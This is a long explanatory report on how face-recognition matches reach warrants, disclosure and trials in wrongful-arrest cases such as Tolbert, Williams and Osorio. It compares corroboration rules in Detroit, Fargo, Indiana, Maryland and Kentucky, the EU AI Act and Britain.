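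Some British shops also use live face recognition to warn staff when a suspected shoplifter comes in. Staff have fewer ways than the police to check someone's identity, so a wrongly flagged customer may struggle to clear up the mistake. To assess such a system, a regulator would need to know how many faces the cameras scanned, how many alerts were wrong, and what staff did after each alert.

The police could test how well officers check matches by occasionally sending them false alerts about volunteers who closely resemble someone on the watchlist. Fingerprint laboratories can run similar tests with decoys. The police could then record how often officers stopped the volunteers, how long they held them and what evidence led them to let the volunteers go.

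## What judges and defendants are told about a match

Officers usually make street arrests without a warrant. Detectives with more time normally apply for one, so a judge can consider the match before the arrest. But the judge sees only what the detectives put in the application, and the defendant later sees only what police and prosecutors hand over.

### False statements in a warrant application

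The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution ordinarily requires a warrant supported by probable cause for a search or seizure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*. An officer swears to a written statement of facts, called an affidavit, and a judge decides whether those facts are enough. For a search warrant, they must show a fair probability that police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. This is much lower than the standard of proof at trial, so even an uncertain lead can help meet it.

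The Supreme Court decided in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978) when a defendant can challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit. The defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that probable cause depended on it. The court then holds a hearing, where the defendant must prove that the officer's knowing or reckless falsehood is more likely than not. If the defendant succeeds and the affidavit does not show probable cause without the false material, the warrant is void and prosecutors cannot use what the search found.

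An omission can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge, or was reckless about doing so, and including the missing fact would have defeated probable cause. Robert Dillon's lawyers alleged such an omission in late November, saying that other face searches had produced contradictory results, which the judge never saw, according to *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026).

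The *Franks* test works poorly against automation bias. Ohio's courts, for example, define reckless disregard as having serious doubts about whether a statement is true. A detective who sincerely believes that software has identified the offender has no such doubts, so trust in the software makes recklessness harder to prove. A written warning that the result is only a lead makes that belief harder to defend.

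### An "identification" in Cleveland

In *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio murder case, a detective received such a warning and left it out of his affidavit. Calabrese (2025) sets out the evidence in her opinion for the state's Eighth District Court of Appeals.

On 14 February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man in dark Adidas clothes shooting another man, who walked home and died. The gunman appeared near an apartment building at 403 East 152nd Street before and after the shooting. The footage was too unclear for police to identify the gunman, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025).

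Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man walk from the area of that building to a shop. They thought his build, hairstyle, clothing and walk were the same as the gunman's. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, an office that analyses information for police. The center ran a search with Clearview AI and gave the detectives Qeyeon Tolbert's name as a lead. According to the affidavit, detectives then learned that Tolbert was on parole and that his registered address was Apartment 1 in the same building.

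Detective Michael Legg applied that day for a warrant to search the apartment. He wrote that police, through the Fusion Center, had "received an identification" of the suspect from surveillance video. He did not mention face recognition or the disclaimer on the center's report, which told investigators to treat the result as a lead, verify it independently and keep it out of court filings. The judge signed the warrant, and officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas jumpsuit. A grand jury indicted Tolbert on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

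The probe image showed the man in the shop, so even a perfect match could not establish that Tolbert was the gunman. That link depended on the detectives' judgement that the man in the shop and the gunman had the same build, clothes and walk. Tolbert's lawyers argued that Legg had not made clear which video the identification came from. Fargo's detectives had a similar gap in their evidence against Angela Lipps, because their probe image came from a fake identity card.

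Legg testified that detectives had also compared the shop stills with other images of Tolbert to verify the match independently. But they were judging the same resemblance again, so the comparison added no independent evidence.

In January 2025 the trial judge held a *Franks* hearing and suppressed everything police had found in the apartment. The judge compared the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant and said an admission of unreliability would have raised a red flag. But the judge did not decide whether Legg had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, or whether the rest of the affidavit was sufficient.

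The appeals court reversed the decision on 25 September 2025 because the trial court had not made those findings, and sent the case back for it to make them. The appeals court did not decide whether the warrant was valid or whether Legg had misled the judge, although some summaries treat the reversal as approval of the warrant.

It also told the trial court to consider *State v. Castagnola*, a 2015 Ohio Supreme Court decision about inferences that officers present as facts. In that case, a detective knew that a suspect had searched court records for an address. He inferred that the suspect had searched online from a computer, but did not tell the judge that this was an inference. Ohio requires officers to disclose the basis of a significant inference so that the judge can test it. An inference is more significant if it bears directly on probable cause and if it rests on complex reasoning.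 Tolbert's lawyers argue that Legg made such an inference when he turned a "likely match" into an identification.

The possible findings have different consequences for the evidence.

| Trial court's finding | What the court does | When the evidence stays in |
|---|---|---|
| Legg made a false statement knowingly or recklessly | Removes the statement | If the rest shows probable cause |
| He hid a significant inference intentionally or with conscious indifference | Invalidates the warrant | Never |
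| He hid a significant inference through negligence | Replaces it with the facts behind it | If the corrected affidavit shows probable cause |

The *Castagnola* rule therefore covers some honest mistakes that the *Franks* test does not. A detective who sincerely mistook a lead for an identification could still have been negligent in presenting it as one.

### Whether the other facts were enough

The trial court suppressed the evidence again, and the state appealed a second time (No. 116018). That appeal was still undecided in June 2026, according to Hoodline's *Cleveland Cops Go All In on Face Scans* (2026).

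The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which supports Tolbert, describes the state's arguments. The state contends that the identification had "no bearing on probable cause to search" the apartment, because officers had watched the suspect use the building's front door, which it says leads only to Apartment 1. If so, police had connected the man to the apartment without knowing his name.

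The ACLU replies that Legg described a three-storey building with several units and never told the judge where the door led. A judge who read only the affidavit would have needed Tolbert's parole address to know which apartment to let police search. Police did record that the front entrance opens directly into Apartment 1, but their supplementary report is dated the day after the judge signed the warrant.

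The ACLU also argues that Legg concealed how tentative the lead was. The search had returned at least eight photographs, and they showed more than one person. The ACLU compares the affidavit with one in a Pennsylvania case, in which an officer wrote that a witness had "recognized" a suspect. The witness had said only that the suspect looked "an awful lot like" the attacker, and a federal court found the officer's wording misleading.

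The state's best argument may be that a truthful account would also have justified a search. If the software had picked the wrong man, he would have been very unlikely to live in the building that police were already watching. Suppose the odds that Tolbert was the man in the shop were 1 to 10 before police checked his address. If the right man had a 50 per cent chance of being registered there and a wrong candidate had a 1 in 10,000 chance, finding him registered there would multiply the odds by 5,000, to 500 to 1. Even if someone had picked him from eight candidates because of his address, the odds would still be about 60 to 1.

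These figures are invented, and they concern only whether Tolbert was the man in the shop. His lawyers argued that a state database report did not list the apartment as his parole address, and that cameras on the night of the murder had shown the suspect going in and out of 363 East 152nd Street, not 403. Legg did not tell the judge this.

The result may therefore depend on whether the court deletes Legg's paragraph about the identification or corrects it. The ACLU wants the court to strike the whole paragraph, which would also remove the parole address and leave only evidence that a man was seen at a building with several apartments. A corrected paragraph would say that an uncertain lead pointed to someone whose registered address matched that building, which is much stronger evidence for a search.

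### What the defence finds out

Tolbert could challenge the affidavit because the prosecutor eventually disclosed the face search to his lawyers. Many defendants never learn of such a search. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records from police departments in 15 states on more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition. The ACLU notes that the Post reported that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants. These records do not establish a national rate of disclosure, and departments that release them may be more open than those that refuse, so the problem could be worse elsewhere.

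Police can conceal a search without writing anything literally false. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of a report in which officers wrote that they identified a vehicle after reviewing footage and carrying out "subsequent investigation". Officers can hide a face search in the same way by mentioning only a photo array in their report.

Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a 1963 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. A face search can produce such evidence. For instance, another person on the candidate list may be the offender, or the operator's edits may have made the probe look more like the defendant. Prosecutors can respond that the search only supplied a name and that the jury will judge the case on other evidence.

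A New Jersey appeals court rejected that position in *State v. Arteaga* in 2023. Police investigating a robbery had sent images to a state intelligence centre, which found no match. New York police then ran their own search and identified Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and witnesses picked him from photo arrays. The court ordered prosecutors to give his lawyers information about the software, its error rates, the images and the other possible matches. The lawyers needed this information to challenge the search that had led to the witnesses' identifications.

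In 2018 a Florida appeals court ruled against Willie Lynch, who wanted the photographs of the other candidates in his case. The court held that he could not show the photographs would have helped him because he could not show that the people in them resembled him, which he could hardly have done without seeing them. Courts have not settled the issue even in New Jersey, where the ACLU and the Innocence Project have filed briefs on the same kind of disclosure in *State v. Miles*, a case in the state's Supreme Court.

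A right to disclosure is of little use if police have not kept the records. In a Minnesota burglary case, *State v. Archambault*, the analyst did not keep the search results, so no court order could have recovered the original candidate list. Running the search again could produce a different list if the agency had since changed its software or gallery.

Disclosure can also come too late. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that, before a defendant pleads guilty, prosecutors need not disclose information that would only undermine their witnesses. A defendant in jail may have to decide on a plea without knowing that a witness picked them from a photo lineup built around a software match.

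### Face matches at trial

Prosecutors can often avoid a dispute over the software's reliability by not using its result at trial. In *Tolbert*, the software had helped police get the warrant that led to the gun, but the state said it would not introduce face recognition evidence. The court therefore did not need a *Daubert* hearing, at which a judge decides whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury.

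In *Archambault*, the software did receive such scrutiny. The defence asked the court to exclude the match and the analyst's testimony, and Judge Andrew Gordon held an all-day hearing. The ACLU attached his September 2024 order to its brief in *Tolbert*.

A man took a television from a clinic in Saint Paul during the unrest that followed the murder of George Floyd in 2020. An analyst at the Hennepin County Sheriff's Office searched for him with software called FaceVACS, which returned 20 booking photographs. She ruled out several people who looked different, compared by eye the image from the clinic with photographs of Gerald Archambault, and passed on his name as a potential lead.

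Gordon ruled that neither the software nor the process that produced the lead gave consistently accurate results. Both failed Minnesota's test for scientific evidence, which requires general acceptance among scientists and reliable use in the particular case. He wrote that the algorithm was designed "to produce possibilities" rather than accurate results.

That description of the software is fair, but it does not by itself show that the analyst was unreliable. A court would need to know how often analysts choose the wrong person from such lists, and White and colleagues' results for passport reviewers are discouraging. Gordon's order does not bind other courts, and agencies may now use better software than Hennepin County had in 2020.

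The charge survived because someone had also named Archambault in a tip, and Gordon considered the tip independent and sufficient for probable cause. Police had circulated the images publicly, so they could get a name without a face search.

### How fingerprint matches reach a jury

A fingerprint match normally reaches the jury through an examiner's testimony, not through the AFIS ranking. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the expert more likely than not has enough facts, uses reliable methods and has applied them reliably to the case.

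The defence can then question the examiner in front of the jury. A lawyer could ask whether the examiner knew the candidate's rank, recorded the latent print's minutiae before seeing the candidate's print, or had a colleague verify the match blind. The lawyer could also ask about error rates, and Justice Department rules prohibit the department's examiners from claiming a rate of zero. A police officer who reports a "93% match" may be unable to explain how the software calculated that number.

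Questioning examiners has limits because they cannot describe an influence they did not notice. An independent expert may also miss the error, as happened in the Mayfield case. These safeguards come too late to prevent an arrest.

A face match can reach the jury indirectly, through a witness who identifies the defendant. If jurors do not know that software selected the defendant for looking like the offender, they have no reason to give the witness's choice less weight.

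Defence lawyers may hesitate to tell jurors how software found the defendant. If it searched mugshots, the explanation would reveal an earlier arrest, which could prejudice the jury. The same problem arises with a search of criminal fingerprint files. A judge could let the lawyer explain that software had compared the image with a large collection of photographs, without saying where they came from.

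### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts' rule-makers have proposed a Rule 707 for machine-generated evidence. If one side offers a machine's output without an expert witness, and Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human expert, the output would have to meet Rule 702's standards. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments.

The rule-makers published the proposal in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. It is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

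Proposed Rule 707 could stop a federal prosecutor from presenting a similarity score through an officer who cannot explain it, unless the prosecutor showed that the system was reliable. It would do little about most of the known wrongful arrests, because the federal rules of evidence generally do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue a warrant, and state courts have their own rules. It also would not cover a search that police used only to find a suspect for a witness to identify.

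### Lawsuits after a wrongful arrest

A person arrested because of a wrong match can sue, but has to overcome the officer's qualified immunity. Officer Richard Jager had this protection in the Reno casino case. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky denied it, at least for now, to a Florence detective who had allegedly relied on face recognition alone.

In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that Detective Ryan Kilmer had him arrested for check fraud without adequately verifying an AI match. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled on 6 November that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech. He saw good reason to think that a judge would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

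Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Meredith was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the start, when a judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Kilmer may later produce evidence that he checked the match in other ways, in which case the ruling would not decide the outcome.

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, over a robbery and carjacking. Face recognition had produced her name, and the victim had then picked her from a photo array. In August 2025, in *Woodruff v. Oliver*, a federal judge ruled for the detective she had sued because Woodruff had not shown that the arrest lacked probable cause.

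The judge in Woodruff's case also criticised the technology, writing in a passage the ACLU quotes that face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the software and errors by its operators. But the victim's identification gave the detective a defence that Osorio says Kilmer lacked. Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal circuit, whose courts generally let officers rely on an eyewitness unless the officers have reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken.

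This approach gives officers an incentive to run a photo array even when it adds little evidence, because an officer who runs one may be much better protected from a lawsuit than one who arrests on the software match alone. A court could reduce that incentive by treating a face search as a reason to doubt the witness's choice.

Other lawsuits end in settlements. The sheriff's office in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, agreed to pay Randal Reid $200,000 over his wrongful arrest, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. A settlement can compensate the person sooner than a trial would, but it leaves no ruling on what the officers should have checked or told the judge.

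## Rules that require independent evidence before action

Many police forces already tell officers to treat a face match only as an investigative lead. Jacksonville Beach put this rule in writing more than two years before its officer sought a warrant for Robert Dillon. ID Tech describes a complaint alleging that police in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy when they arrested Alain Osorio. Near Baltimore, Alonzo Sawyer spent nine days in jail despite a similar directive, according to The Markup's *These wrongly arrested Black men say a California bill would let police* (2024).

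Detroit's experience is especially discouraging because its rule came with more safeguards. The city's first policy, in 2019, barred officers from making an arrest solely on a match, required a supervisor to approve each match and made misconduct punishable by dismissal, according to the local news outlet BridgeDetroit. Police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, while that policy was in force.

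### What a "not solely" rule permits

Osorio alleges that Florence's detective broke such a rule by relying on the match alone. But an officer can follow the rule and still arrest the wrong person, because almost anything added to the match means that the arrest no longer rests solely on it. Of the ten wrongful arrests compared earlier, six followed a photo array and two followed an officer's own comparison of the faces. Read literally, a "not solely" rule clearly forbids only the other two, those of Osorio and Randal Reid.

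A stronger rule has to specify what evidence counts, who checks it and when, what officers must record, and what happens if they ignore the rule. The ACLU alleges that Jacksonville Beach's order left nearly all of this out. It did not specify what evidence officers needed before a photo array or a warrant application, what they had to tell the judge, or whether a supervisor had to review the case.

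Evidence can also be independent of the match but too weak to justify an arrest. In the earlier example, the candidate had a 4.5 per cent chance of being the offender. If the offender is known to drive a particular model of car, and the candidate drives one too, as would 1 in 20 innocent candidates, the chance rises to about 49 per cent. If phone records instead place the candidate at the scene, and only 1 in 1,000 innocent candidates would have such records, it rises to about 98 per cent. Both facts are independent of the face match, so a rule that requires only independence would treat them alike.

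### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in downtown Detroit. A face search of the surveillance video led police to Robert Williams. They showed six photographs to a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft, and asked the employee to pick out the man in the video. The employee chose Williams. This identification added very little to the evidence from the face search, because the employee was also comparing Williams's face with the video.

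Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. His 2021 lawsuit alleged that the detective's omissions from the warrant application misled the judge, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability and paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

The settlement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) bars Detroit police from arresting anyone, or seeking an arrest warrant, based on a face match alone. Adding a photo lineup, the usual next step, is not enough. Officers need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as phone data or DNA.

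A supervisor must also find independent evidence against the suspect before officers show anyone a photo array. Only a witness who saw the offender in person may view it, which would have ruled out the Shinola employee. An officer who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may tell the witness about the face search.

The policy requires two examiners and a supervisor to sign off on the lead, and then two commanding officers to approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. It does not require the second examiner to work without knowing the first one's choice, so the second review may add little, for the same reasons as in fingerprint verification. The commanders' review is more useful because they can ask what evidence there is besides the resemblance.

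The examiners' report must show the probe before and after any editing and list anything that makes it less reliable, such as poor light. It must also state how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database and when each was taken. If the software returned one old photograph but not five recent ones of the same person, the match deserves more suspicion. Officers must attach the report to any warrant request for the person it names and give it to prosecutors if charges are filed.

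The penalty for breaking the policy is dismissal. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the settlement and the city may not weaken the new protections. Detectives in units that use face recognition must also learn how a search works, how image quality affects it, and that studies have found the technology less accurate for people with darker skin.

Detroit's ban on relying on a match covers arrests and arrest warrants but not search warrants, so police can still cite a match when they ask a judge for phone records that might confirm or refute it. This is a reasonable compromise if the judge knows how weak the lead is, since a search of phone records usually does less harm than an arrest. But the ban would not have prevented a dispute like the one in *Tolbert*, where police used a match to search a home.

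The settlement also required an audit of cases from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or arrest warrant followed a face search lead. If the arrest or warrant was based on a match alone, or on only a match and a lineup, police had to notify the prosecutor. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had finished the audit, but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

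### Detroit's searches since the settlement

Face searches in Detroit have almost stopped. The table combines BridgeDetroit's figures with the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026). The 2023 figure is an estimate based on the department's statement that searches fell by 91 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

| Period | Searches | Searches that produced a lead |
|---|---|---|
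| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| 2023 | About 100 | Not reported |
| 2024 | 28 | Not reported |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 of 9 |
| 1 January to 15 February 2026 | 0 | None |

The department attributes the decline to its stricter policies. It announced some of them in August 2023, after Woodruff sued and while Williams's case was still pending, so the settlement was not the only cause. The rules may have discouraged detectives from requesting searches at all, since a lead now brings more work and a risk of dismissal.

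The share of searches that produced a lead also fell. If the true rate were still 60 per cent, nine searches would produce one lead or none only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Examiners may have become more cautious, or detectives may now request searches only in cases with unusually poor images, but the counts do not show which.

Detroit has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can tell how many offenders police now miss. The department obtained about 69 leads in 2020 and one in 2025. Some of the 69 must have pointed to innocent people, but if even a few led to the conviction of violent offenders, the loss of such leads is serious.

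### How other American rules compare

The Fargo Police Department adopted a new policy on 25 March 2026, after its detectives' mistakes in the Angela Lipps case. The policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), allows searches for unknown suspects in felonies and serious misdemeanours when other attempts at identification have failed. Before a case that used face recognition goes to a prosecutor, a supervisor must review whether independent evidence supports the match.

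| Rule | What must support a match | Main check | Could a photo array be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | Independent, reliable evidence | Two commanders, before arrest | No |
| Fargo | Independent steps and evidence | Supervisor, before the case goes to a prosecutor | The policy does not rule it out |
| Indiana | Other evidence, before a lineup | Police, before the lineup | Police need other evidence to hold one |
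| Maryland | Independently obtained evidence | Judge, before a warrant | Depends on whether it counts as independent |
| Kentucky model policy | Corroborating evidence | Two examiners check the match | Yes |
| New Jersey bill | Would limit matches in arrest warrants | Not yet law | Not yet law |
| EU AI Act | Something besides the software's output | Two people, with an exception for police | The Act does not rule it out |

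Fargo's detectives may now use only approved centres, such as the state's intelligence centre or the FBI, to run a search, and may not ask another police department to do it. This addresses part of what went wrong in the Lipps case, where detectives had not known which image West Fargo's software had searched. Fargo requires a record of each search's purpose and results, but does not explicitly require the record to include where the submitted image came from. Detectives could still misunderstand what a match shows if they submit a photograph from a forged card.

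The policy lists phone data, bank records and open social media accounts as examples of evidence that can support an identification. Social media can provide independent evidence, such as a dated video from another city, but comparing the suspect's photographs by eye, as Fargo's detective did with Lipps, does not provide any.

Fargo's policy also calls for training on automation bias and monthly audits of searches and case outcomes, but it states no penalty for violations. Requiring detectives to try other methods first should reduce the number of searches. But detectives will then tend to search in cases where they have little other evidence, so an innocent candidate may be harder to rule out.

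Indiana's law, in force since July 2025, applies earlier in an investigation. The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) bars police from holding a lineup with a suspect identified by face recognition unless they have "other evidence, in addition to" the technology. The original bill required a basis "independent of" the search, but a Senate committee replaced that phrase, according to the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025).

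The change may matter because a detective's opinion that the two faces look alike is arguably additional evidence, but it is not independent of the match. The section also restricts lineups rather than arrests, so a detective who skips the lineup and makes an arrest based on a personal comparison would not violate it.

The committee's bill also required fillers to match the witness's description of the offender, which makes a lookalike less likely to stand out. If police ignored the lineup rules, the defence could cite this to argue that the witness was mistaken, but the bill did not automatically exclude the identification. Innocence Project's *Indiana Passes First Eyewitness Identification Reform Bill* adds that police must tell witnesses that the suspect may not be in the lineup.

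Maryland's 2024 law comes closer to Detroit's standard. A match cannot be the sole basis for probable cause or a positive identification, and police also need independently obtained evidence. Prosecutors can still argue that a witness's choice from a photo array meets this test, since the witness had not seen the search result. The defence can answer that the suspect was in the array only because the software had returned a lookalike.

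Kentucky's law relies on agencies to adopt written policies. The Kentucky League of Cities' *Facial Recognition* (2025), a model policy, states that a match does not establish probable cause for an arrest or a search warrant. But it lists eyewitness identification as a form of corroboration, so an officer could follow it and repeat the error in the Dillon case. It does include a simple and useful check of whether the candidate was in custody or dead at the time of the crime. It also requires a second examiner and annual audits, with internal discipline or criminal charges for violations.

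Applying the match rule to search warrants gives people more privacy than Detroit's policy does, but it can prevent police from getting the records they need to check a match. Lipps's bank records cleared her, and Fargo's detectives might have needed a court's permission to see them. A rule could avoid this problem by letting police request a narrow set of records based on an openly described lead, while requiring stronger evidence for a home search or an arrest.

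New Jersey is considering several bills. A committee has advanced one that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Another, A-759, would require the attorney general to study the technology's accuracy and recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). That bill would not itself stop an arrest based on a weak match.

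### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, which include most police face search, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on the output, interpret the output correctly, and choose to disregard it. A company could meet this duty with clear warnings and a way to reject every candidate.

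Article 14 also forbids users of remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The word "separately" should help, but the Act does not clearly require the second person to work without knowing the first person's answer. The preamble suggests that automatic logs of the two verifications could be enough.

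The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A country could therefore exempt its police from the rule.

Under Article 26, police searching recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. But they do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts directly linked to the crime. A search to identify the burglar from the camera footage described in the first section would probably fall under this exception.

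Police must document each use in the case file and submit annual reports to regulators. They may not base a decision that harms someone legally "solely" on the search output, wording that leaves the same gap as many American policies. Each member state decides whether to fine its public authorities for breaking the Act.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. Separate limits on police use of live face recognition in public places have applied since February 2025.

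### Britain's approach

Britain regulates police face recognition through data protection, equality and human rights law, together with police policies and guidance, but has no statute specific to the technology. The Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework in December 2025. The High Court's 2026 ruling on the Metropolitan Police's use of live face recognition left the existing approach in place.

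The two visual checks of matches to stored images do not add independent evidence. British police normally need reasonable suspicion to arrest someone without a warrant, so a match may contribute to an arrest without any specific type of corroboration.

The rules for later identification procedures do not fully solve the problem either. The code of practice for England and Wales requires a video lineup to include at least eight other people who resemble the suspect, not the offender, so an innocent person who looks like the offender can still stand out. A rule like Detroit's, which requires independent evidence before the lineup, would address this more directly.

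### Bans, mandatory corroboration or better training

Supporters of a ban doubt that rules can make officers disregard a convincing match. Nijeer Parks, who was wrongly arrested in New Jersey, argued that police will not do their job once software gives them a name. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, praised Detroit's policy to BridgeDetroit but said police should run no face recognition searches, citing the technology's unreliability, especially on darker skin.

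According to the ACLU's complaint in the Dillon case, at least 20 jurisdictions have banned police face recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont. *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) describes a revived bill that would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance unless Congress explicitly authorised it. In Milwaukee, every member of the public who spoke during hours of testimony to the police oversight commission opposed the technology, according to TMJ4's *MKE police chief outlines facial recognition limits as residents voice concerns* (2026).

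A ban on police face searches would prevent the wrongful arrests that begin with them, if officers obey it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches despite their cities' restrictions. A ban would also stop police from finding offenders through face searches and then confirming the matches with other evidence.

Police can still use those leads when corroboration is mandatory. Phil Mayor, another ACLU lawyer, told ABC News that Detroit's officers can follow up a match with "old-fashioned police work" to see if there is reason to suspect the person. The Policing Project at New York University, whose report Milwaukee's commission reviewed, also accepts the technology only with strong safeguards.

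Requiring corroboration before an arrest protects innocent people who have no alibi, because police are unlikely to find records placing them at the crime scene. These suspects then do not have to look for proof of their innocence from jail.

Police representatives often argue that internal policies and training are enough. A law enforcement official quoted by the Minnesota House of Representatives said an outright ban "deprives the public and victims of the benefits of this technology", and that his office already required other evidence to identify a suspect. Michigan's state police warn that a ban would make investigations slower and more expensive. Vendors make a similar argument, and Clearview AI has told officers that its results are not definitive and that they must verify them.

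The known arrests in departments with written policies weaken the claim that a policy is enough by itself, though the benefits are real and a careful department may need little outside pressure. Training on automation bias may also have limited effect, since participants in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment followed misleading labels even after the researchers told them to ignore the labels. A commander who refuses to approve an arrest without phone or bank evidence can block one based only on a match, even if the detective is still biased.

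A ban on these searches is easier to justify if officers will not follow corroboration rules honestly, or if the searches rarely help. If most matches are right and commanders reliably reject the wrong ones, requiring corroboration would preserve most of the searches' benefit. Published figures do not establish how often matches are right or how often commanders reject the wrong ones.

### Whether the rules reduce wrongful arrests

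No published study shows that any of these rules has reduced wrongful arrests. The most useful evidence comes from Detroit, where the last publicly known wrongful arrest after a face search was in 2023. But the number of searches there has fallen so much that a gap this long would be likely even if each search carried the same risk as before.

Detroit's rules have probably reduced the risk of wrongful arrest by reducing searches, but there is too little evidence to tell whether they have made each search safer. If Detroit ran about 100 searches a year for six years before the stricter policies took hold, its three known wrongful arrests amount to roughly one for every 200 searches. At that rate, the 37 searches in 2024 and 2025 would produce about 0.2 wrongful arrests on average, with an 83 per cent chance of none. Some errors may also not have come to light yet.

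The case for requiring independent evidence therefore rests mostly on how past arrests happened. Based on the known facts, Detroit's current rule would have forbidden all ten arrests compared earlier, while the Kentucky model policy would have let a photo array count as corroboration in six of them. These are judgements about what the policies allow, and they assume officers would have followed the rules.

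No one has published a before-and-after comparison of wrongful arrests for Fargo, Indiana or Maryland, and the relevant EU duties do not yet apply. Counting known wrongful arrests would be a slow way to test these rules, because a single department may have none for years even if its practices are poor.

Police could learn more by recording what happens to every lead. Suppose examiners send detectives 200 candidates, and the detectives find location or bank records that rule out 40 of them. The department would know that at least a fifth of its leads were wrong, and could check how many of those 40 people witnesses would have wrongly identified in a photo array. Fargo's monthly audits of case outcomes could provide some of this information if its police department published them. Detroit's completed audit could already show how many past arrests lacked independent evidence.
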